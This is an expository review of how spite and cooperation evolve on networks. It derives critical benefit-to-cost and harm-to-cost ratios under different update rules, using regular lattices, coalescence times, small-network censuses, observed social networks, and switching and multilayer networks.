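The model population has N sites with one individual on each, and two graphs describe its structure. The *dispersal graph* gives the share of each individual's offspring that goes to each site. The *interaction graph* gives the strength of each individual's effect on every other. The two graphs can differ, as when a plant shades the plants beside it but its seeds land farther away.

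One individual dies and one reproduces in each round. The first step selects an individual from the whole population, and the second selects one from the sites connected to it by dispersal. Costs and harms can affect either step. Which step they affect depends on the order of events and on whether the behaviour changes fecundity or survival:

| | Payoffs affect fecundity | Payoffs affect survival |
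|---|---|---|
| **Birth, then death** | First step | Second step |
| **Death, then birth** | Second step | First step |

The usual birth-death and death-birth models are the two in the fecundity column. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) analysed all four combinations and found only two different conditions for success, one for each step.

When death comes before birth, who gains from harm to an individual depends on whether the harm affects survival or fecundity. If the harm shortens a neighbour's life, the victim's own neighbours compete to fill its site, so those that gain are one dispersal step from the victim. If the harm instead reduces the victim's fecundity, as in the usual death-birth model, its rivals for a vacant site gain, and they are two dispersal steps away. Grafen and Archetti (2008), in *Natural selection of altruism in inelastic viscous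 homogeneous populations*, call these sets of individuals "circles of compensation" because they absorb the places that others lose and give up the places that others gain.

### Deriving the two conditions

As in the dispute over indiscriminate harm, the effect of harm depends on the victim's *value* to the actor, which is the actor's similarity to the victim minus its similarity to the individuals that take the victim's places. If this value is negative, the harm helps to spread the actor's genes.

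The values follow from the fact, used in *Evolution of cooperation in a finite homogeneous graph* (Taylor, Day and Wild, 2007), that every individual is a copy of a parent that lived one dispersal step away. An actor is therefore about as similar to any other individual as it is, on average, to that individual's neighbours. Rare mutations make the first similarity slightly lower than the second, by the same amount for every other individual. In units of that amount, everyone else has a one-step value of −1. The values must add up to zero across the population, so the actor's value to itself is N − 1.

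If payoffs act on the first step, a spiteful actor loses c(N − 1) through its own cost and gains h through the harm. Spite is favoured when

h > c(N − 1).

This is Hamilton's condition for a small mixed population. It does not depend on the number of neighbours, so every regular lattice of the same size gives the same threshold.

If payoffs act on the second step, the compensation falls one dispersal step further out. An individual's two-step value is its own one-step value plus the average one-step value of its neighbours. The actor's two-step value is therefore (N − 1) − 1, or N − 2. To find a neighbour's value, we now use k for the number of neighbours each individual has. One of the neighbour's k neighbours is the actor, with a value of N − 1, and the other k − 1 each have a value of −1. Their average is N/k − 1, so the neighbour's two-step value is N/k − 2.

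Help is therefore favoured when b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2). If k is less than N/2, this gives

b/c > k(N − 2)/(N − 2k).

If k is greater than N/2, a neighbour's value is negative. Selection then opposes help at any price and favours spite when

h/c > k(N − 2)/(2k − N).

If k is exactly N/2, a neighbour's value is zero and selection favours neither.

In a population much larger than k, the condition for help becomes b/c > k. Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues proposed this rule in 2006, using an approximation. Chen (2013), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, proved it for large graphs on which every individual has k neighbours, and derived the exact condition for finite ones. The proof holds for any values of b and c, including negative ones, so it covers harm, whereas the simulations by Taylor and colleagues, on graphs of 6 to 20 individuals with three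 neighbours each, tested only help.

### A population of ten

With ten individuals and second-step payoffs, the actor's value to itself is 8. If everyone has three neighbours, a neighbour's value is 10/3 − 2 = 4/3, so selection favours helping only if the benefit is more than 8 ÷ 4/3 = 6 times the cost. With six neighbours, the value is −1/3, so selection favours harming only if the harm is more than 24 times the cost. With nine neighbours, everyone is connected to everyone else, the value is −8/9, and the harm must be more than 9 times the cost.

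The table compares these thresholds with those for two other update rules. Under *imitation* updating, a random individual either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities that depend on how well each is doing. The imitation thresholds come from Chen's exact formula.

| Neighbours | Birth-death | Death-birth | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Harm above 9 | Help above 6 | Help above 21 |
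| 6 | Harm above 9 | Harm above 24 | Harm above 16.5 |
| 9 | Harm above 9 | Harm above 9 | Harm above 9 |

The bottom row is the benchmark for full mixing, which *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) gives as a critical ratio of −(N − 1). Under death-birth updating, removing links from the fully connected network makes spite harder to evolve. The threshold rises from 9 with nine neighbours to 10.7 with eight, 14 with seven and 24 with six. With five neighbours there is no threshold for either behaviour, and with four or fewer the network favours help. Under birth-death updating, removing links does not change the threshold. A regular lattice never makes spite easier to evolve than full mixing does under either rule, as long as individuals harm the same neighbours to which they send their offspring.

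The differences in fixation probability are small. Suppose each unit of payoff changes reproductive success by 0.1 per cent, and a spiteful act lowers the actor's payoff by 1 unit and does 20 units of harm. In a population of ten, a neutral mutant has a 10 per cent chance of taking over. By Débarre and colleagues' formula for second-step payoffs, a spiteful mutant's chance is about 10.05 per cent with nine neighbours, 9.99 per cent with six and 9.83 per cent with three.

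Allen, Lippner and Nowak studied networks in which links can differ in strength and individuals can have different numbers of neighbours, provided that the strengths of each individual's links add up to the same total. They summarise such a network by its *effective degree*, which replaces k in the death-birth formula. It is a weighted average dominated by the individuals with the fewest effective neighbours. In one example, very weak links join two groups of ten. In one group everyone is connected to everyone else, and in the other each individual has two neighbours in a ring. The effective degree of the whole network is about 3.3, and selection favours helping when the benefit exceeds 4.4 times the cost. The fully connected group on its own would favour harming when the harm exceeds 9 times the cost.

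### Does the update rule matter in nature?

Birth-death updating favours spite on a lattice where death-birth updating favours cooperation, but Grafen and Archetti argue that the order of birth and death cannot in itself be biologically significant. What matters is how far the resulting competition extends, so a biologist would want to know whether harming an individual opens places for its immediate neighbours or for individuals farther away.

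Births and deaths in real populations do not follow a fixed order either. Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, studied a rule that uses death-birth updating in some rounds and birth-death in the rest. They found that in large populations only pure birth-death updating removes the effect of structure entirely. In small populations a mixture can still favour spite. Averaging the two sets of values for ten individuals with three neighbours each gives a neighbour a negative value until death-birth rounds make up three sevenths of the total. In a population of 100 the threshold is about 3 per cent, so spite requires nearly pure birth-death updating in all but very small populations.

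Grafen and Archetti also considered populations in which several adults die in the same season. Kinship and competition then balance at a distance between one and two dispersal steps. Effects on survival are compensated at one step, which is closer than this distance, so neighbours have a lower value than distant individuals. Selection can therefore favour shortening a neighbour's life for a reason that is absent when adults die one at a time. They find that the disadvantage to neighbours shrinks as more adults survive from one season to the next.

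The distance between actor and victim also affects whether the harm counts as spite. With first-step payoffs, a fraction 1/k of the places that a neighbour loses goes to the actor. Since k is at most N − 1, an actor that does a neighbour more than c(N − 1) of harm always gains more than it loses, so Patel and colleagues would class the harm as selfish. But everyone else has the same value of −1, however far away they live, so selection favours harming a distant individual under the same conditions. That harm is spite even in the strict sense, because none of the freed places goes to the actor. They go to the victim's neighbours, which are very slightly more similar to the actor than the victim is.

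### Harming individuals where few offspring go

A lattice can make spite easier if the interaction and dispersal graphs differ. A neighbour's two-step value is N/k − 2 because a fraction 1/k of the actor's offspring goes to the neighbour's site. For any other individual, the value is Nd − 2, where d is the fraction of the actor's offspring that goes to its site. If the actor harms only individuals to which it sends no offspring, d is zero and the condition becomes

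h > c(N − 2)/2.

In a population of ten, the threshold is then 4 instead of 9. An example would be a ring in which offspring settle next to their parents and each individual harms the one opposite.

*The evolution of helping and harming on graphs* (Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter, 2007) gives a similar rule for populations with a group at each site. Selection can favour costly help to another group if the fraction of the actor's offspring that goes there exceeds 2 divided by the number of groups, and costly harm if the fraction is lower. With one individual per site and equal dispersal to k neighbours, the fraction is 1/k, so selection can again favour help when k < N/2 and harm when k > N/2.

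The same principle applies inside a group. *Antisocial rewarding in structured populations* (dos Santos and Peña, 2017) combines relatedness and local competition in a single coefficient, which can be calculated for groups in which individuals die one at a time and payoffs affect fecundity. The table uses this coefficient for 20 individuals in five groups of four, where individuals interact only with other members of their group.

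| Young that stay in their group | Behaviour favoured | Required ratio to cost |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Help | Above 9 |
| 30% | Harm | Above 39 |
| 20% (full mixing) | Harm | Above 19 |
| None | Harm | Above 9 |

At 40 per cent, selection favours neither help nor spite. When most young stay, group members are close relatives and help can evolve. When all the young leave, parents and offspring always live in different groups, so an individual's groupmates are less similar to it than average. Spite can then evolve with less than half the harm it requires under full mixing. Group structure therefore favours spite most when individuals interact within their group but their young settle in other groups. Staying at home, the usual reason for expecting structure to matter, works against spite.

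### Dividing harm and cost between survival and fecundity

An act can also affect both steps at once. Débarre and colleagues asked how a spiteful individual's cost and harm should be divided between them. On a lattice where offspring never replace their own parent, the values derived above give these weights:

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| **Each unit of harm** | 1 | 2 − N/k |
| **Each unit of cost** | N − 1 | N − 2 |

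Selection favours spite when the weighted harm exceeds the weighted cost. Harm is more effective on the first step, since N/k is always greater than 1, and the cost is slightly lower on the second. When death comes before birth, the best form of spite is therefore to shorten a neighbour's life at the expense of one's own fecundity. When birth comes first, the best form is to reduce a neighbour's fecundity at the expense of one's own survival.

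The placement of harm matters far more than the placement of cost. In Débarre and colleagues' example, the harm is 50 times the cost and each individual has three neighbours. With 12 individuals, each unit of harm on the second step has a weight of −2, so it disadvantages the actor. If the whole cost is on the second step, spite is favoured only when less than 27 per cent of the harm is also on that step. With 24 individuals, the limit is 8 per cent. With 60, no division favours spite, because the weighted cost is 58 and the weighted harm cannot exceed 50.

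If an individual's offspring can replace it, the best step for the cost may change. In a population of 12 where a third of offspring stay at the parent's site, each unit of cost has a weight of 11 on the first step and 14 on the second, so it is better to bear the cost on the first. The best step for the harm stays the same. Altruism works the other way, because help is most effective on the second step. Débarre and colleagues therefore suggest that selection will favour behaviour that is spiteful in the first step and altruistic in the second. When death comes first, an example would be an act that shortens a neighbour's life but makes it more fertile.

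### Where the balance fails

These results assume a constant population size, so another individual takes every place a victim loses. Taylor called an environment *elastic* if it can accommodate extra offspring without displacing others. Help is more valuable in such an environment because the young it produces do not have to displace relatives. For the same reason, harm is less effective, since fewer of the young it prevents would have displaced anyone. Taylor added that no location can expand indefinitely, so this advantage for altruism is temporary unless the altruistic gene reaches other places with room to grow.

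Even in a population of constant size, exact cancellation requires rather special conditions. Whitlock (2011) argues that altruism can evolve in patches if the effective population size, which reflects how many individuals contribute genes to later generations, is smaller than the actual population size. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* shows that limited movement can favour altruism when how readily individuals leave depends on crowding. Taylor found that timing matters too. If the young help one another before dispersing, the extra survivors spread out and compete less with their relatives.

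Other departures favour harm. In one of Taylor's examples, plants stand in a row, their ovules stay in place and their pollen can travel one site in either direction. A plant that helps another two or more sites away reduces its own inclusive fitness, even if the help costs it nothing. By the same calculation, it would increase its inclusive fitness by harming that plant.

The balance need not hold when individuals recognise their kin. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* examines large populations divided into islands and finds that selection can favour spite even when the actor loses more offspring than the victim. This happens when an actor that stays on its home island harms a non-relative that also stays there, because the reduced competition benefits the actor's close relatives on the island. Selection cannot favour such spite on a lattice with indiscriminate harm, where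 the harm must be many times the actor's own loss.

Débarre and colleagues also assume weak selection, so their formulas may not apply to lethal acts. They assume that every site has the same position in the dispersal graph and that offspring are as likely to move from one site to another as the reverse. These assumptions exclude most real contact networks, where a few individuals have many neighbours and most have few.

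## Any fixed network

In 2017, Allen and colleagues published an exact condition for weak selection on any connected network that does not change over time, including networks in which some links are stronger than others. For a decade after Ohtsuki's rule for regular networks, nobody had such a condition for networks in which some individuals have more neighbours than others. *A most cooperative network*, an account of the work by one of the team, says that many researchers thought the problem intractable. An efficient method for selection of any strength would imply P = NP, a statement about computation that the vast majority of mathematicians believe to be false, but Allen and colleagues found that this difficulty disappears when selection is weak.

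### Meeting times

The method traces ancestry backwards. Under death-birth updating without selection, an individual's parent occupied a random neighbouring site, that parent's own parent occupied a random neighbour of that site, and so on. A line of ancestors therefore follows a random walk on the network. If links differ in strength, the walk follows stronger links more often.

We can trace the ancestors of two individuals at once by using one walker for each and moving one of the two, chosen at random, at each step. Eventually the walkers land on the same site, which means they have reached a common ancestor. The average number of steps this takes is the pair's *coalescence time*, or meeting time.

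Suppose a single mutant appears at a random site. Allen and colleagues prove that a pair's meeting time equals the expected number of rounds in which the two have different strategies before one strategy takes over. Close relatives have short meeting times, so they rarely differ in strategy.

The meeting time of two different individuals is 1 plus the meeting time after the next move, averaged over the possible moves. This gives one linear equation for each pair, so a network of 100 individuals requires 4,950 equations. Allen and colleagues solved the equations for a sparse network of 1,000 individuals in 12 seconds on a laptop.

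The condition for spite uses averages of these times. For random walks of n steps, t_n is the average meeting time between the individuals at the two ends of the walk. Each walk starts at an individual chosen with probability proportional to its number of links. A two-step walk may end where it began, in which case the meeting time is zero.

### The critical ratio

Under death-birth updating, individuals compete with those two steps away, so selection favours spite only if a spiteful individual has, on average, a higher payoff than a random individual two steps away.

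Let T be the expected time until one strategy takes over. A spiteful individual pays c throughout this time. Its rival two steps away is also spiteful for a time T − t₂, so the difference in cost is ct₂. The spiteful individual suffers harm from a neighbour for a time T − t₁. The rival suffers harm from its own neighbour, three steps from the first individual, for a time T − t₃. The difference in harm is h(t₁ − t₃). T cancels out, and spite is favoured when

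h(t₁ − t₃) > ct₂.

For help, −h becomes b, and the same condition gives the critical ratio

(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁).

If t₃ is larger than t₁, an individual's neighbours are more like it than its rivals' neighbours are. The ratio is then positive, and no amount of harm makes spite succeed. If t₁ is larger, the ratio is negative, and no benefit is large enough to make cooperation succeed. If the two times are equal, the ratio is infinite and the network favours neither. Fotouhi, Momeni and colleagues (2018) point out in *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* that, when the ratio is negative, the network promotes spite more strongly the closer the ratio is to −1.

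### The triangle and the complete network

In a triangle, each of three individuals has links to the other two. Two walkers at different corners have an even chance of meeting at each step, because whichever one moves can go to only two places and the other walker occupies one of them. Their meeting time is therefore 2. The three averages follow:

- A one-step walk always ends at a different corner, so t₁ = 2.
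- A two-step walk returns to its start half the time, so t₂ = ½ × 2 = 1.
- A three-step walk returns to its start a quarter of the time, so t₃ = ¾ × 2 = 1.5.

The critical ratio is 1/(1.5 − 2) = −2, so the triangle favours spite when the harm is more than twice the cost.

On the triangle, when one individual dies, the other two compete for its place. If one of the three is spiteful, it loses c, while each social individual has one spiteful and one social neighbour and loses h/2 on average. The spiteful individual has the advantage when h/2 > c. If two are spiteful, each of them loses c + h/2 on average and the social individual loses h, which gives the same condition. In the Prisoner's Delight, c is 1 and h is 4. If each unit of payoff changes reproductive success by 1 per cent, a spiteful mutant takes over a social population about 33.5 per cent of the time, and a social mutant takes over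 a spiteful population about 33.2 per cent of the time.

In a complete network of N individuals, where everyone is linked to everyone else, the meeting time of any pair is N − 1. The averages are t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = t₁ − (N − 2)/(N − 1). The critical ratio is therefore −(N − 1), which is Hamilton's condition again.

All pairs in this network have the same meeting time, so t₃ falls below t₁ only because a three-step walk can return to its start. When it does, the rival's neighbour is the spiteful individual itself, and the harm falls directly on a competitor. Such walks rarely return in a large population, so the harm must be very large for spite to be favoured.

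### Why a star favours neither behaviour

In a star, one individual, the hub, is linked to all the others, and each of the others, called leaves, is linked only to the hub. A walker on a star alternates between the hub and a random leaf. A walk of one or three steps therefore always has the hub at one end and a random leaf at the other, so t₁ and t₃ are equal and the critical ratio is infinite.

This is because neither help nor harm changes the outcome of any competition. When a leaf dies, only the hub can fill its place. When the hub dies, the leaves compete, but the hub was their only partner, so it helped or harmed them all equally. Competitors differ only in their costs, so selection opposes both cooperation and spite.

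The same is true of any *complete bipartite* network, in which individuals are divided into two sets and each is linked to everyone in the other set but no one in its own. All the competitors for a vacancy have the same neighbours, who treat them all alike.

### Every network of up to seven individuals

Allen and colleagues calculated the critical ratio for every possible connected network of up to seven individuals with links of equal strength.

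| Individuals | Connected networks | Can favour cooperation | Can favour spite | Favour neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 112 | 43 | 65 | 4 |
| 7 | 853 | 400 | 450 | 3 |

At every size in the table, at least half of the networks can favour spite, while the share that can favour cooperation rises from none to 47 per cent. The networks that favour neither are all complete bipartite, except for one with six individuals, which consists of two triangles with links between matching corners. Everyone in that network has three neighbours, and a regular network favours neither behaviour when the number of neighbours is exactly half the population.

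With four individuals, the only network that can favour cooperation is a line. The star and the square, which are both complete bipartite, favour neither cooperation nor spite. The three networks that contain a triangle favour spite, because in a triangle an individual's neighbours are also each other's neighbours and so compete with it for the same vacancies.

### What makes the ratio negative

The sign depends on how often the choice of a partner is returned. Let pᵢ be the probability that, if individual i picks a random neighbour and that neighbour picks one in turn, the neighbour picks i. Allen and colleagues show that, if no individual has a link to itself,

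t₃ − t₁ = Σ πᵢτᵢpᵢ − 2,

where πᵢ is individual i's share of all link ends and τᵢ is the average time that two walkers starting together at i take to meet again. Spite can be favoured when the sum is below 2.

In a regular network, τᵢ is N and pᵢ is 1/k, so the sum is N/k, which is below 2 when each individual has more than N/2 neighbours. A negative sign is therefore easier to obtain in small populations and dense networks. Strong ties between pairs have the opposite effect because they raise pᵢ. In *Perturbation theory for evolution of cooperation on networks*, Meng and Masuda (2022) found that, across a range of networks, removing a single link lowered the threshold for cooperation in most cases, and adding one tended to raise it.

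But the average number of links does not determine the sign of the critical ratio. Suppose that, in a population of 100, 98 individuals are each linked to the same two hubs, and the hubs are also linked to each other. The average individual has fewer than four neighbours, yet by Allen and colleagues' formula the network favours spite when the harm exceeds about 196 times the cost. Almost every individual that dies is an ordinary one, and the two hubs then compete to fill its place, so harm between the hubs matters. The harm must be large because each hub's payoff is an average over 99 partners. Without the link between the hubs, the network is complete bipartite and favours neither behaviour. Even a full list of how many neighbours each individual has does not determine the critical ratio. Allen and colleagues found networks of six individuals with identical lists but different ratios.

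Links from individuals to themselves, which represent self-interaction and replacement by one's own offspring, also work against spite. If each individual in a complete network is as likely to meet and replace itself as any other individual, the two terms in the critical ratio's denominator balance and spite is never favoured. Forber and Smead similarly removed the spite effect by letting individuals meet themselves. *Evolutionary Dynamics with Self-Interaction Learning in Networked Systems* (2025) shows that, in regular networks, still stronger self-interaction can favour cooperation even when the network is dense.

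The sign can also depend on the initial number and positions of mutants. *Properties of interaction networks, structure coefficients, and benefit-to-cost ratios* (Richter, 2018) studied regular networks of 8 to 14 individuals using the *structure coefficient*, which is above 1 when a network can favour cooperation and below 1 when it can favour spite. With a single mutant, the coefficient depends only on N and k, and it is exactly 1 when everyone has N/2 neighbours. With two or more, it also depends on the network and on how the mutants are arranged, and it can be higher or lower than the single-mutant value. Two networks that both have a coefficient of 1 with one mutant may therefore have different coefficients with several.

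### How much harm a negative ratio requires

If the ratio is negative, selection favours spite once the harm is large enough, but the harm required can be very large. The thresholds below come from Allen and colleagues' formulas for death-birth updating. A wheel is a ring of individuals who are each also linked to a central hub.

| Network | Individuals | Harm-to-cost ratio for spite | Ratio in a complete network |
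|---|---|---|---|
| Complete network with one link missing | 4 | 3.99 | 3 |
| Triangle with a fourth individual attached to one corner | 4 | 6.8 | 3 |
| Wheel with a ring of four | 5 | 6.3 | 4 |
| Two triangles sharing one corner | 5 | 17 | 4 |
| Wheel with a ring of seven | 8 | 329 | 7 |
| Two linked hubs and 98 others | 100 | 196 | 99 |

All six networks count as favouring spite, but all six make it harder to evolve than full mixing does. The wheel of eight is the extreme case because its t₁ and t₃ are almost equal. According to *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations*, the ratio for wheels is negative for up to eight individuals and positive for larger populations. A wheel of eight therefore barely favours spite, but counting signs gives it the same weight as the triangle, where the harm needs to be only twice the cost to the actor.

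### Can a network make spite easier than full mixing?

Allen, Lippner and Nowak studied networks in which every individual's link strengths add up to the same total. Under death-birth updating, none of these networks has a lower threshold for spite than the complete network, whose threshold is N − 1. This is because the threshold falls as effective degree rises, and the effective degree of these networks cannot exceed N − 1, the value for the complete network.

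For networks in general, Allen and colleagues prove only that the ratio's absolute value is greater than 1, meaning that harm must always exceed cost. They leave open whether the ratio can come close to −1 on any network. By their formula, some networks have a lower threshold than full mixing does. One example is the triangle with a fourth individual attached. Making the fourth individual's link a tenth as strong as the others lowers the threshold from 6.8 to about 2.3, compared with 3 in a complete network of four. As the link weakens further, the threshold approaches 2.

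The number of loosely attached individuals does not affect this limit. If 97 individuals have sufficiently weak links to a triangle, spite is favoured in a population of 100 when the harm is only slightly more than twice the cost, instead of 99 times the cost. The 97 almost never place offspring in the triangle, so the three individuals there determine which strategy takes over. Spite therefore succeeds for the reason Hamilton gave, that very few individuals are effectively competing.

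Another exception arises under birth-death updating, for which Allen and colleagues also give a formula. The threshold for spite is 16/9 (about 1.78) for three individuals in a line, compared with 2 in a triangle. A star of 100 individuals favours neither behaviour under the other update rule, but under birth-death updating it is much more favourable to spite than a complete network of the same size, with a threshold of about 2 compared with 99.

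This result depends on how the model counts payoffs. Allen and colleagues' standard model averages an individual's payoff over its partners. A spiteful hub in the star of 100 therefore loses c only once, while each of its 99 leaves loses the full h because the hub is its only partner. This difference gives the star its apparent advantage. If payoffs are added up instead, the hub loses c for every leaf it harms. The same method then gives a threshold of 2.4 for the line of three and about 101 for the star of 100, both slightly higher than in a complete network.

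These thresholds also assume that a mutant is equally likely to appear anywhere, but its position can matter. *Reproductive Value in Graph-structured Populations* (2013) gives a birth-death example in which spite emerges more easily at an end of the network than at the hub.

### Larger random networks

Allen and colleagues also calculated the ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 individuals. It was positive for 71 per cent of them and negative for 29 per cent. As the average number of neighbours rose, cooperation generally became harder and then impossible, although the ratio varied widely among networks with the same average.

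The 71 per cent figure applies to the sample of networks that Allen and colleagues chose. They generated the networks by ten methods, and the mix of methods determines how many of the networks are dense. Five of the methods, which supplied 800,000 networks, add individuals that each form at most ten links, so the average individual has no more than about 20 neighbours. Another method, which supplied 100,000, links every pair with the same probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. By the rule for regular networks, about half of these should have a negative ratio, since the average individual has more than N/2 neighbours when the probability is above one half. For a separate set of larger networks, they capped the probability at 0.25, so the same rule would predict a positive ratio for almost every network made by this method.

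Counting every possible network once, as in the census of small networks, avoids choosing a method but is not neutral either. The great majority of possible large networks have about half of the possible links. This puts them close to the point where a regular network switches from favouring cooperation to favouring spite, and near that point the thresholds for both are very high. Neither count estimates how common spite should be in nature, which would require knowing what networks organisms form and how much harm they can do for a given cost.

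Ranking networks by their critical ratios is further limited because, as McAvoy and Allen note, the ratio only partly describes how readily a behaviour becomes established. A network's sign can also change when it is connected to another network. Fotouhi and colleagues show that two complete networks that each favour spite can favour cooperation once a single link joins them.

### Human and animal networks

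Allen and colleagues applied the formula to seven observed social networks. The three largest all have positive ratios, so under death-birth updating they cannot favour spite of any strength.

| Network | Individuals | Average number of links | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and co-workers in the Framingham Heart Study | 5,253 | 6.5 | 7.96 |
| Facebook contacts | 4,039 | 43.7 | 48.5 |
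| Co-authors in general relativity and quantum cosmology | 4,159 | 6.5 | 6.6 |

These networks are far too sparse to favour spite the way a dense regular network does. In a regular network the size of the Facebook sample, each person would need more than 2,019 contacts for the ratio to become negative.

The four animal networks record associations among bottlenose dolphins, grooming among rhesus macaques, and group membership among Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses. The zebra and wild ass networks are dense and behave like well-mixed populations if every observed association counts equally, but both can favour cooperation if associations that occur more often than expected by chance count for much more than the rest.

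Allen and colleagues caution that a critical ratio applies to a particular behaviour and depends on what the links represent. The standard formula uses the same links for social interaction and reproduction, but the offspring of two zebras that often graze together do not necessarily compete for the same places.

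## Networks that switch or are coupled

A negative critical ratio applies to one set of links and one game that stay the same until one strategy has taken over. If either changes before then, spite may have to do more or less harm to be favoured, or the ratio may turn positive, and then no amount of harm is enough. The sign depends on whether an individual's neighbours are more like it than its rivals' neighbours are. Changing the links can therefore reverse the sign, while changing only the payoffs usually just moves the threshold.

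### Joining separate groups

Fotouhi and colleagues found that joining two complete networks of n individuals each with a single link changes the critical ratio from −(n − 1) to almost exactly n². For two networks of 10, it goes from −9 to about 99.9.

The rule for regular networks roughly explains this. Joining the groups doubles the population but leaves almost everyone with the same n − 1 neighbours, so individuals who were linked to everyone else are now linked to slightly less than half of the population. This is only just past the point at which a regular network begins to favour cooperation, so cooperation still needs a very large benefit. With m large groups in a ring, each individual is linked to about 1/m of the population, and the critical ratio falls to about nm/(m − 2). For groups of 100, the ratio is about 300 with three groups and 125 with ten.

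By the same rule, too many links between the groups make the network favour spite again. With two groups of n individuals, if each has one partner in the other group, everyone has n neighbours in a population of 2n, and the network favours neither behaviour. If each has two partners in the other group, the network favours spite at a threshold of n² − 1. For two groups of 10, this threshold is 99, compared with 19 if all 20 individuals mixed freely.

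The groups must also be of similar size. Suppose a single link joins a complete network of 200 to one of 100. Most individuals are still linked to more than half of the population, and Allen and colleagues' formula still gives a negative ratio. But spite is harder to favour than before, because the harm must be more than 700 times the cost, compared with 199 and 99 times in the separate groups.

The critical ratio also depends on how groups are connected. Fotouhi and colleagues placed intermediaries between two equal groups. For groups of 100, the critical ratio is about 10,000 with a direct link, 4,030 with one intermediary and 360 with a chain of two. Joining two stars has a much stronger effect. A single star favours neither behaviour, but if a link joins the hubs of two equal stars, then when one hub dies, its leaves must compete for its place with the other hub, which has partners of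 its own. Help can now change the outcome, and in large stars the critical ratio is only 2.5.

Less regular networks gave similar results. Fotouhi and colleagues took ten random networks of 40 individuals each and tried all 1,600 possible links between each pair of networks. In most cases the joined network was much better for cooperation, but joining helped least when one of the networks had a ratio of −50, which favoured spite most strongly in the sample. In four friendship networks, from schools and a karate club, the whole network was always better for cooperation than the communities within it. The researchers found no case in which sparsely joining two networks that favoured cooperation produced one that favoured spite.

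### Two networks that alternate

Links can also change over time, as when animals gather in one season and scatter in the next. In *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks*, Su, McAvoy and Plotkin (2023) derived a condition for populations whose network changes at random times, independently of the individuals' strategies. They allow any number of networks, but their main example has two.

In the first network, half of the population forms a star and the other half a complete network, with one link between the hub and a member of the complete network. In the second network, the two halves swap roles. Each individual's payoff is the total from all its partners, and strategies spread by death-birth updating.

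Either network, if it stays fixed, favours cooperation only in populations of fewer than 17. By Su and colleagues' formula, the benefit must exceed about 390 times the cost in a population of 16. In larger populations, each network favours spite instead. The harm must exceed about 162 times the cost in a population of 18, 41 times in a population of 40 and 64 times in a population of 100. In very large populations the threshold approaches N/2, about half of what full mixing requires. Like some other networks, these make spite easier than full mixing does, because the dense half largely determines which strategy takes over.

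When the networks alternate, with each lasting one generation on average, the critical ratio is positive at every population size and is 7 in large populations. A generation here is long enough for each individual to update its strategy about once. Alternating between the networks therefore favours cooperation at a moderate benefit, even in populations of 17 or more, where neither network alone favours it at any benefit.

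Su and colleagues explain this by following a few cooperators in each half. In the star, cooperation spreads quickly once the hub cooperates, because the leaves can copy only the hub. In the dense half, cooperators lose ground because each of them helps many defectors who compete with it. If the network is fixed, cooperation takes over the star and then stalls. It can enter the dense half only through the one member linked to the star, and when that member cooperates, it helps the many defectors around it. Eventually defection reaches the hub and spreads through the star as well.

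If the network switches in time, the half in which cooperation has just spread becomes dense and starts to lose cooperators, while the other half becomes a star in which the few remaining cooperators can multiply. Su and colleagues calculated that in a population of 40, with a benefit 10 times the cost, the average gain in the star exceeds the average loss in the dense half. Cooperation therefore grows in both halves over a full cycle.

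The effect can also be explained by *reproductive value*, the chance that an individual's descendants eventually take over when selection is absent. Under death-birth updating on a fixed network, it is proportional to the individual's number of links. In a population of 100, the star half holds only 4 per cent of the total reproductive value, so selection for cooperation there has little effect overall. Switching gives the star half more weight, because a lineage that establishes itself there will soon occupy the dense half.

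This works only if the networks switch fast enough. In very large populations, the critical ratio rises from 7 when each network lasts one generation to about 16 when each lasts ten. If the networks last long enough, the ratio turns negative again and selection favours spite. Su and colleagues write that this happens at about 2.4N generations, where N is the population size, but their formula gives about 1.4N, or some 1,400 generations in a population of 1,000.

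The two halves can differ in size. With a 70:30 split and a switch every generation, the critical ratio in large populations is about 8.6. In a larger example, with four stars and four dense groups in a population of 1,200, the fixed network already favours cooperation, with a critical ratio of 188. Switching lowers this ratio to 3.5 but does not change its sign.

Switching does not always help cooperation. When Su and colleagues alternated between two random networks without communities, cooperation became harder because the changes broke up clusters of cooperators. They also split the links of a single network between two alternating ones. The more unequal the split, the higher the threshold for cooperation, which roughly doubled in the extreme case. With an unequal split, the whole population becomes dense at once, and defectors can invade the clusters that formed while it was sparse.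 In networks with communities, by contrast, dense and sparse regions exchange places.

The reversal also depends on the update rule. Under birth-death updating, the two-community population favours spite whether or not the network switches. Switching brings the negative ratio closer to zero, which Su and colleagues describe as making spite harder to evolve. The usual interpretation is the opposite, since spite needs to do less harm at a ratio of −10 than at −20.

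### Coupling with the spread of opinions

People who interact in one setting often influence one another in a second, where nobody has to choose between helping and harming. Bhaumik and Masuda (2026), in *Coupling with opinion dynamics promotes prosocial behavior in multilayer networks*, modelled this with two networks, or layers, that contain the same individuals. In the first layer, they play the donation game. In the second, a new opinion, worth r to its holder, competes with an established one, worth 1. An individual's total payoff from both layers determines how readily its strategy spreads in the first layer and its opinion in the second.

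A spiteful individual now has an advantage if it is more likely than its rivals to hold the better opinion. In the notation used for fixed networks, the condition for spite becomes

h(t₁ − t₃) > ct₂ + (r − 1)φ.

The number φ is positive if rivals two steps away are more likely than the spiteful individual to hold the new opinion, and negative if they are less likely. The times t₁, t₂ and t₃ play the same role as before, but here they depend on which individual is spiteful first.

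Coupling therefore lowers the harm needed for spite when the new opinion is better (r above 1) and tends to go with spite, or when it is worse (r below 1) and tends to go with the rivals. In the opposite situations it raises the harm needed. If r is 1, the opinion layer makes no difference. The sign of t₁ − t₃ depends only on the first layer, so coupling moves the threshold but does not turn a network that favours spite into one that favours cooperation. The exceptions that Bhaumik and Masuda found occur only when r is so large that weak selection no longer holds.

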